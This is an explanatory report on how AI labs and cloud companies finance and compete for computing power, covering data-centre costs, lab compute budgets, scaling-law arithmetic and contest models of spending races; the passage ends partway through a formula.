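# Investor money and the race for computing power among AI labs

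## What AI labs buy when they buy compute, and who pays for it

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run AI models. The companies that develop the most advanced models, or labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they compete for compute as well as for researchers and customers. Others pay much of the cost up front. Cloud companies buy most of the chips and put up most of the buildings, lenders and shareholders supply a growing part of the money, and several of the leading labs rent compute. In their latest reported quarter, five American technology companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

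Compute has no single unit. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, chip makers in chips, utilities in gigawatts and investors in dollars. Converting between these units requires assumptions, so two honest estimates of the same data centre can differ by billions of dollars.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and making and using it consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers together. An ordinary processor does these multiplications a few at a time. An AI chip spreads them over thousands of small cores working in parallel. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the gain in speed at several orders of magnitude. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images. Google has its own tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has its Trainium chips.

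Labs use these chips for training, experiments and inference. To train a model, tens of thousands of chips process a body of data and adjust the model's numbers until it captures the patterns in the data. A single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in The New York Times in August 2026. Training works best when very fast connections link the chips. Experiments are mostly smaller runs, in which researchers test a method or a mixture of data before they commit to a large run. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer its users. Every answer takes some compute, so the cost of inference grows with the number of customers, whereas the cost of a training run doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

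AI labs use compute to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train large models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. Within research and development, most of the compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Largely the same hardware can do all of this work, so you can't tell from a chip order whether the buyer wants a better model or simply has more customers than it can serve.

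### One gigawatt, from design to rent

A gigawatt is a billion watts of electric power. The industry measures data centres in gigawatts because a site's power supply stays the same when its owner replaces the chips. By its own figures, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts available at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Supplying roughly 1.5 million American homes would take 1.9 gigawatts.

A gigawatt of AI capacity begins with a chip design. Nvidia leads this business, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom helps large data centre owners such as Google design their own chips. The designers rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to make the chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars each. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly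 all of this memory. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then assemble chips, memory and cabling into racks, cabinets that each work as one large computer. As Carpinelli and colleagues point out, a few firms with high profit margins dominate each main segment of this industry, so a shortage at one of them can delay everyone further down the supply chain.

The racks go into a building with transformers, backup generators and cooling. In June 2026, analysts at the research firm Bernstein calculated that each gigawatt of a site's power can support about 3,557 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, or some 256,000 GPUs, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 220 kilowatts. Racks use about 78% of a site's electricity, and cooling and other overheads use the rest.

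Bernstein priced each rack at $9.1 million and all of them at $32.3 billion. Land, buildings and electrical and mechanical equipment added $15 billion, for a total of $47.3 billion. The share spent on "chips" depends on what the word includes. The racks make up 68% of the total. The GPUs alone, at about $55,000 each, come to roughly $14 billion, or 30%, and including their high-bandwidth memory raises the share to about 38%.

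金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that in October Bernstein cut its price for the rack to $7.52 million, mainly because it had changed its assumptions about memory prices and storage, and put the whole gigawatt at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion. Vera Rubin is at the top of that range and OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, is near the bottom. The cheaper racks explain only about $5.6 billion of the drop for Vera Rubin, so Bernstein must have lowered something else as well. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost at $50 billion the same month, including land, power and cooling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Huang sells the most expensive part and was arguing that delay costs operators dearly, which is a reason to prefer Bernstein's figure. However, industry estimates in the Times article ranged from $40 billion to $60 billion. A fair estimate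 for a gigawatt ordered in late 2026 seems to be about $40 billion, with a wide margin either way.

Electricity, which dominates public argument about data centres, is a small part of the cost of running one. Bernstein's June estimate was $1.3 billion a year for power, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, against $7.9 billion a year for depreciation, the loss in value of the equipment and buildings spread over an assumed life of six years. Epoch AI has a model of its own, built on the older Blackwell generation of Nvidia racks, in which a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year all told. If the computing equipment lasts three years the annual cost rises to $13 billion, and if it lasts seven it falls to $7 billion. Nobody yet knows which is right. (Epoch AI's gigawatt covers the computing equipment only, while Bernstein's covers the entire site, so the two totals do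 not line up exactly.)

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller firms, in OpenAI's case mostly on contracts that run for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' data centres, which they share with search, advertising and, at Google, outside cloud customers. OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of what a renting lab pays. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore near $17 billion. Its capacity in 2025 averaged perhaps 1.25 gigawatts, so it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt that year. This is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of what a gigawatt costs its owner per year, but no higher than the owner's cost if the chips wear out or become obsolete in three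 years.

### Who pays

The largest payers are the hyperscalers, the companies that own the most data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They record their purchases as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. For years their other businesses brought in enough cash to cover this spending, but for most of them that is no longer true. In the quarter that PYMNTS examined, the five together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its own spending.

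Lenders and shareholders fund the rest of the spending on compute. The five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares and that Meta is seeking $95 billion.

Neoclouds are smaller companies that rent out AI chips, which they usually buy with borrowed money. Two of the best known, CoreWeave and Nebius, plan to invest about $38 billion and $27 billion in 2026, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). They borrow on much harder terms than the hyperscalers. In October 2026 the yield on CoreWeave's bonds, the annual return buyers demanded for holding them, came close to 15%. Hyperscalers compete with neoclouds but also rent from them. Mint's *Strategic shift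 or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that when Microsoft trimmed its spending forecast in October, it blamed late delivery of GPU capacity it had arranged to rent from outside providers.

The labs pay for rented computing power with revenue from customers and money from investors, some of whom also supply that computing power. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic. SpaceX, the rocket maker that now runs xAI under the name SpaceXAI, rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

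Chip makers also help pay for the goods they sell. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's planned $95 billion issue, according to Finance.ua. Governments have so far played a smaller part as buyers. In June 2026, Young Liu, the chairman of the server assembler Foxconn, named governments as one of four main groups of customers, alongside labs, cloud companies and ordinary businesses, but thought they were still exploring what they wanted (董, *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*). Governments also pay in other ways. The United States subsidises domestic chip factories, and China's latest five-year strategy calls for a connected national network of data centres.

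### The present scale

Satariano and colleagues put the five hyperscalers' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $400 billion in 2025 and cite a Goldman Sachs projection of about $750 billion for 2026. The best guide to individual companies' spending is what they tell investors each quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects these figures for the four largest, and International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) adds Oracle. Firm numbers for 2027 are scarcer, because most of the companies have promised only that spending will rise. Mint (2026) gives analysts' August estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending, and 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) gives a consensus estimate for the four largest companies combined, which the investment bank Jefferies compiled in November.

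| | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn | "meaningfully more" (company) | Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | $301bn (analysts) | Fitzgerald; Mint |
| Microsoft | about $170bn | growth in the year to June 2027, no figure (company) | Fitzgerald; Microsoft |
| Meta | $135–145bn | in the four-company estimate only | Fitzgerald |
| These four together | $720–740bn | $1.04tn (analysts) | Fitzgerald; 金融界 |
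| Oracle | about $55.7bn (year to May 2026) | $90–95bn (year to May 2027, company) | International Business Times |

The 2026 column shows company guidance for the calendar year, except for Oracle, where it shows the fiscal year that ended in May. Microsoft's $170 billion is for calendar 2026, although its fiscal year runs from July to June.

Not all of this money buys AI chips. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. The labs also use only part of what the cloud companies build. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the developers of frontier models. Accounting changes can also alter reported spending even when the number of chips stays the same. In July Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, which turned many future leases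 into a type that does not count as capital expenditure. Its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although its investment plans had not otherwise changed.

The estimates for 2027 deserve even more caution. Analysts have spent two years raising forecasts that proved too low, and Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes as high as $1.163 trillion. But Christopher Wood of Jefferies, which reported the $1.04 trillion consensus, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

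Companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the equivalent of about 16 million were running, according to estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The lower number assumes that a chip takes three months to get from sale to operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, so one of Google's newer TPUs counts as about 2.3. The method covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and relies on speeds from specification sheets, and most of its estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The world total was about 2.4 million H100 equivalents in March 2024. According to the Times article, the total doubles roughly every nine months, and at that pace it would exceed 40 million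 by December 2026.

Spending on this scale raises three questions. The first is how money becomes compute, since a higher share price or a new bond adds no computing power until a factory delivers the chips and a utility connects the site. The second is who gains from the spending, which could be the labs, their landlords, the chip makers, or the customers who may end up with cheaper AI. The third is how the spending affects safety if a lab that wants to slow down must keep paying for chips it has promised to rent.

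## What a lab gains from having more compute

A lab can use extra compute to train a better model, speed up its research or serve more paying customers. These uses compete, since a chip that is serving customers can't be used for training at the same time. They also support one another, because a better model attracts customers, and the lab can use their payments to rent more chips for research.

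### A better model

Most of a model's general ability comes from pretraining, in which it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each next one. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

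L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a lab with more compute can enlarge the model, the text or both. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that it should enlarge both at about the same rate.

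The 2022 paper "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicts a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by adding two penalties to a fixed minimum of 1.69, one for limited parameters and one for limited training data. For the paper's own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties total 0.247 and the predicted loss is 1.937. Ten times the compute would allow about 3.16 times as many of each, or 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties would then total 0.175 and the predicted loss would be 1.865, a drop of 0.072, or less than 4%. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.051.

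A small fall in loss can be worth a large increase in compute, because loss is an average per token and small gains per token multiply over a long text. A fall of 0.072 raises the probability of each correct token by about 7% on average, which makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about 1,300 times as probable. Customers pay for finished jobs, and small gains per step multiply in a similar way over a job with many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job without an error 37% of the time, compared with 61% if it gets each step right 99.5% of the time.

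OpenAI's measurements show that a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI tests on its own program code, so these figures can't be compared with Hoffmann's. A lab that pays for a large training run can use the formula to predict the model's loss fairly well, but not what the model will be able to do. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

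A lab with a more capable model also earns more from the same chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, calculates that if one H100 chip could run a model that matched a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the going rate. Running millions of such models would push salaries down.

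Labs can now use compute to improve models after pretraining as well as during it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks such as maths problems or programs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Labs have also taught models to reason at length before they answer, which takes extra compute for every question. Neither gain appears in pretraining loss. Mint's *Explained*, citing Pachocki's post, notes that reasoning improves a model drastically without changing its loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

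In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, came from later stages of training and from reasoning, because the loss hardly changed. The exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and described as probably the largest model in the world. It scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 31% for the original GPT-4, so the extra scale helped. But OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o1 was better on most problems, according to a former OpenAI executive quoted in Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models. The speed-up appeared in three of its four measures, but not in a coding test that allows five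 attempts and no outside tools.

Pretraining has since recovered. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the same data as evidence from inside a closed lab that pretraining has not plateaued. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's way of measuring the loss produced the bend in the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, and such a large drop across several models is unlikely to be an accident.

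Because of these changes, a lab can now improve its answers by using more compute each time a customer asks something, as well as during training. So a lab that runs short of chips may have to give worse answers as well as fewer of them.

### Faster research

To test a new method, researchers train small models with and without it, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. With more chips, they can run more of these trials at once and run them closer to full size. A method that succeeds raises the lab's algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of ability it gets from a given amount of compute. Halving the compute needed for a result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and the lab can use the method again in every later model.

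Research also uses compute in a newer way, because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the work of writing code and running experiments. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Growth that fast can't last long, but it means that a researcher's productivity now depends partly on how many chips the lab allocates to the researcher's agents.

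### More customers

A lab gains most directly from extra compute when it is turning customers away, and in 2026 several labs were. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes how labs were rationing compute in April. OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora, partly to free compute, and set new daily limits for some subscribers. Anthropic metered use during busy weekday hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded the same month that even record spending was not buying the industry enough compute to meet full demand.

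Labs can get more work out of the chips they have. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a little over a third of the growth therefore came from getting more out of each unit of compute.

The best evidence on how a lab divides its compute is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, a document American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't publish an exact split, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked out limits on the split from the accounts.

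| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers, and about two thirds or more went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Its revenue was nearly seven times the cost of serving its paying customers. Anthropic could not have stopped the research and kept the difference for long, because customers were paying for models that earlier research had produced, and they would leave once rivals had better ones.

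The prospectus also gives revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio counts compute for both research and service. Over those five quarters, revenue grew about 30-fold, from $376 million to $11.6 billion, while the compute bill grew about sixfold.

Anthropic gives two reasons why revenue grew so much faster, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Better models made its technology cheaper to develop and serve, and it had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the bill didn't rise with demand. The second reason makes the $2.08 a poor guide to what the next dollar will earn, because Anthropic had ordered a fixed stock of chips when it expected far fewer customers, and demand then exceeded what it had.

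The next quarter's results support this. Anthropic had to rent about $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices, and revenue per compute dollar fell to $1.72, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. From the second quarter to the third, compute spending rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion. That is about $1.25 of new revenue for each new dollar of compute, well below the earlier $2.08. Some of the new compute went to research, which earns nothing in the same quarter, so the return on chips used for customers was probably higher than $1.25.

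Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It started from a lower base than OpenAI. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*, while OpenAI's compute budget was near $17 billion. If both growth rates held, which would be difficult for either company, Anthropic's annual spending would pass OpenAI's around 2028. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute, since a lab that pays higher rents gets fewer chips for its money.

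### Does the lab with the most compute win?

Labs with more chips do not always have better models or more revenue. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model now takes, and judges that three of them are not getting success for their money. Meta is one of the three, and the essay blames dysfunction and changes of leadership for its failure to produce a leading general model. In early 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had taken about ten times the training compute of the best rival models and was only somewhat better. Erdil attributed this to xAI having worse algorithms.

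Better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A lab could then match last year's model with a sixth of the training compute. At that rate, having twice a rival's training compute is equivalent to having algorithms about five months more advanced. That is a real advantage, but a good research team could plausibly overcome it. The comparison assumes that efficiency improves smoothly and means the same thing at every scale, and neither is certain.

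In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They combined scores on many benchmarks into an index and found that since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster progress, and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

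METR argues that growth in training compute did not speed up and so cannot explain why progress did. Training compute may still have grown throughout. The finding also covers only training compute. The AI that helped Anthropic's researchers ran on chips too, and its cost is part of the $5.93 billion or more that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use. Extra compute may therefore have contributed a good deal to the acceleration without being used for larger training runs.

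Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR thought other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Explanations also differ for the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic credits human research but withholds the details, while *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, considers more training compute another likely factor. OpenAI attributes the recent fall in its loss mainly to long-term investment in both research and compute, and only partly to automation.

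Revenue doesn't follow compute closely either. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. OpenAI's compute budget for the year was $50 billion, so it was earning less than a dollar for each dollar budgeted for compute. OpenAI was also planning on a larger scale, with a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the roughly 16 to 17 gigawatts that Anthropic had secured for the coming years, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙), a summary of reporting by The Information in September.

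Some of this difference has little to do with whose models are better. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. But having too few chips also hurt Anthropic. Its revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the quarter before, while it rationed capacity and rented more at high prices. Daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, grew tenfold between early August and late October. Customers were also starting to watch their AI bills, so the shortage doesn't explain all of Anthropic's slowdown. Still, a lab can evidently take the lead with less compute and then have its sales limited by the shortage.

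People who expect compute to decide the outcome point out that algorithms and chips multiply each other's effects. A method that makes training six times as efficient is equivalent to five million extra chips for a lab that has one million, and to ten million extra for a lab that has two million. Better algorithms therefore give a lab more reason to buy chips. Researchers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to those algorithms.

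Whitfill, Snodin and Becker turn this reply into a mathematical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They start from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, as they assume, then growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, and a compute slowdown would slow both algorithmic progress and growth in the time horizon. Their assumptions rule out a case in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, so the model isn't evidence against it. METR's finding of faster progress without faster growth in training compute makes that case harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

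How much the next batch of chips adds to research is still uncertain. METR saw no sign that a lack of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly over the following 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in the result. Anthropic was already putting about two thirds of a rapidly growing compute budget into training, research and internal use, so this does not show that a lab with far fewer chips could do the same research. Chips are also harder for rivals to copy than algorithms. A lab that leads on algorithms has to keep finding new ones, because researchers change employers and rivals work out each other's methods.

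## When competition for compute is a race and when it is ordinary investment

A chip used to serve a paying customer earns the same fee whether its owner has the most chips in the industry or the fifth most. But some of a lab's other gains depend on its rank. Many customers want the best model, so a lab that doubles its compute may win few of these customers if every rival doubles too.

Spending on compute is a race when each lab's spending depends on what its rivals spend, because its reward depends on its position relative to them as well as on its output. It is ordinary investment when a lab compares the cost of a chip only with what customers will pay for the chip's work. If its rivals vanished, a lab that builds for customers would keep building, and probably build more, while a lab that was only racing could stop.

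Competition alone isn't enough to start a race for compute. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) presents a model in which two developers decide how capable an AI to build and pay for the energy it needs. Competition cuts their profit margins, which makes each more careful about costs. Both still build at the frontier, but only if the market is large enough to keep margins from getting too thin.

### Patent races and capacity that deters rivals

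Economists developed much of the theory of races by studying firms that compete for a patent. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each make one investment in research. A larger investment makes an early breakthrough more likely, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the total research effort, multiplied by the chance that any firm has succeeded by then. The notes *Loury (1979)* (2010) compare this formula with the one for a contest, in which only the share matters.

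Suppose two equal firms together produce a breakthrough every two years on average. The chance that either succeeds within two years is 63%, so each firm has about a 32% chance of winning by then. If both double their effort, these chances rise to 86% and 43%. Neither firm has gained on the other, but the breakthrough will probably come sooner.

AI labs resemble Loury's firms to the extent that more compute brings better models sooner. But no patent shuts out the lab that comes second, and labs revise their spending every few months. The economist Jennifer Reinganum called models like Loury's static because each firm picks a single level of investment. She built a model in which rivals can vary their spending over time.

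A company can also build capacity to keep rivals out. Michael Spence (1977) described how an established firm can hold spare capacity as a threat to flood the market if a newcomer enters. Avinash Dixit (1980) asked when a newcomer should believe that threat. Once a firm has paid for a plant, it gains from selling at any price above its running costs. If capacity costs $60 per unit to build and $20 to run, a newcomer needs a price of at least $80 to cover its costs, while the owner of a finished data centre will keep selling at $30. The newcomer can foresee this and may stay away.

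Deterrence works if rivals build less, and that hasn't happened in AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that capital expenditure at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft jumped together in 2023. Some of the largest owners of computing power also rent it to labs they compete with. Anthropic's contracts include at least $114.5 billion of TPU capacity from Google and up to $120.5 billion from SpaceXAI, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that wanted to deny its rivals compute would be unlikely to sign such contracts, though Google also owns part of Anthropic. Chips also lose their value within years, so buying them deters rivals less than building a factory that lasts for decades.

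### The Tullock contest

The simplest model of a race is the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Rivals spend money to win a prize, each rival's chance equals its share of the total effort, and the losers don't get their money back. Let two labs buy x and y units of compute at a cost of c per unit, and let V be the value of the prize. The lab that buys x units can expect a profit of

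V × x / (x + y) − c × x

One more unit raises this lab's chance of winning by y / (x + y)². It should keep buying until the value of that improvement, V × y / (x + y)², falls to c. When the labs are equal, x = y, so V / (4x) = c and each buys V / (4c) units. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can do better by changing only its own purchase.

Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth $400 billion. Each spends $100 billion, has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of $100 billion. If both spent only $50 billion, their chances would still be even and each would expect a profit of $150 billion. But either lab could then raise its spending to $91 billion, which would lift its chance of winning to 65% and its expected profit to $167 billion, while the other lab's expected profit would fall to $91 billion. Both labs would therefore prefer that each spend $50 billion,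 but neither can safely cut its spending to that level alone.

Cheaper chips don't help the labs either. If c halves, each lab buys twice as much compute, spends the same $100 billion and still has an even chance. (This assumes that factories can make the extra chips; if supply is fixed, the labs' money determines the price instead.)

The best amount to spend depends on what the rival spends. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) finds a contestant's best reply by comparing the benefit of one more unit of spending with its cost. Here, if the prize is worth V dollars and the rival spends R dollars, the best reply is √(V × R) − R. With a $400 billion prize, a lab should spend $75 billion against a rival that spends $25 billion, $100 billion against one that spends $100 billion, and $75 billion against one that spends $225 billion. If the rival spends $400 billion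 or more, the lab should spend nothing.

A racing lab doesn't always match its rival's spending. When its rival spends more, a lab that is ahead also spends more, while a lab that is behind cuts back. When the two are level, a small change in one lab's spending gives the other almost no reason to change its own. A race between evenly matched labs is therefore hard to detect from their spending alone.

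With n equal labs, each spends (n − 1) × V / n². For the same $400 billion prize, this gives:

| Number of labs | Each spends | All spend | Chance of winning | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100bn | $200bn | 50% | $100bn |
| 3 | $89bn | $267bn | 33% | $44bn |
| 5 | $64bn | $320bn | 20% | $16bn |
| 10 | $36bn | $360bn | 10% | $4bn |

As more labs join the race, each spends less, but their total spending rises. With very many labs, that total approaches the full value of the prize, leaving almost no profit.

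### How well the contest fits AI labs

AI has no single winner so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI both earn large revenues. The same arithmetic can still apply when rivals divide the prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* and the textbook *An Introduction to Contests* both point out that the formula can give each rival's share of a prize instead of its chance of winning the whole. Half of a $400 billion market is worth as much on average as an even chance of all of it, so a lab that cares only about average profit spends the same in both cases. Rivals can therefore be in a race even if none of them takes everything, but only if what they compete for is limited in size.

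Labs are also far from equal. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the contest for rivals that have different costs and value the prize differently. If one of two labs pays twice as much per unit of compute, then by the paper's formulas both spend $89 billion, but the lab with cheaper compute gets twice as much of it and has a two-thirds chance of winning. A lab with two equal rivals does best to buy nothing if it pays at least twice as much per unit as they do. With four equal rivals, it does best to buy nothing if it pays at least a third more.

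OpenAI rents its computing power, so it probably pays more per gigawatt than an owner would, yet it plans to expand enormously. This is consistent with the model if OpenAI values the prize more than its rivals do, because only the ratio of cost to valuation matters. OpenAI could also make up for expensive chips with efficient algorithms, or expect its customers to cover the cost.

Compute is not the only input, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI's revenue with fewer chips. Economists allow for this by raising each rival's effort to a power, ε, before they calculate the shares. At ε = 1 the contest is the one above, and at ε = 0 spending has no effect on who wins. Between these values, Corchón's survey gives each lab's equilibrium purchase as ε × (n − 1) × V / (n² × c). At ε = 0.5 two equal labs would spend $50 billion each instead of $100 billion, and a lab with twice its rival's compute would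 have a 59% chance of winning instead of 67%. Nobody has measured ε for AI. Loss falls only slightly when compute increases tenfold, which suggests that ε is low, but it could be higher if a slightly better model wins a large share of customers.

The basic contest is most misleading in treating the spending as useless to everyone except the winner. Customers get better and more plentiful AI, and they pay for it. Corchón includes such gains by letting the prize grow with the rivals' total effort. Each lab then receives its share of a fixed prize, plus an amount a for every unit of compute it buys:

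V × x / (x + y) + a × x − c × x

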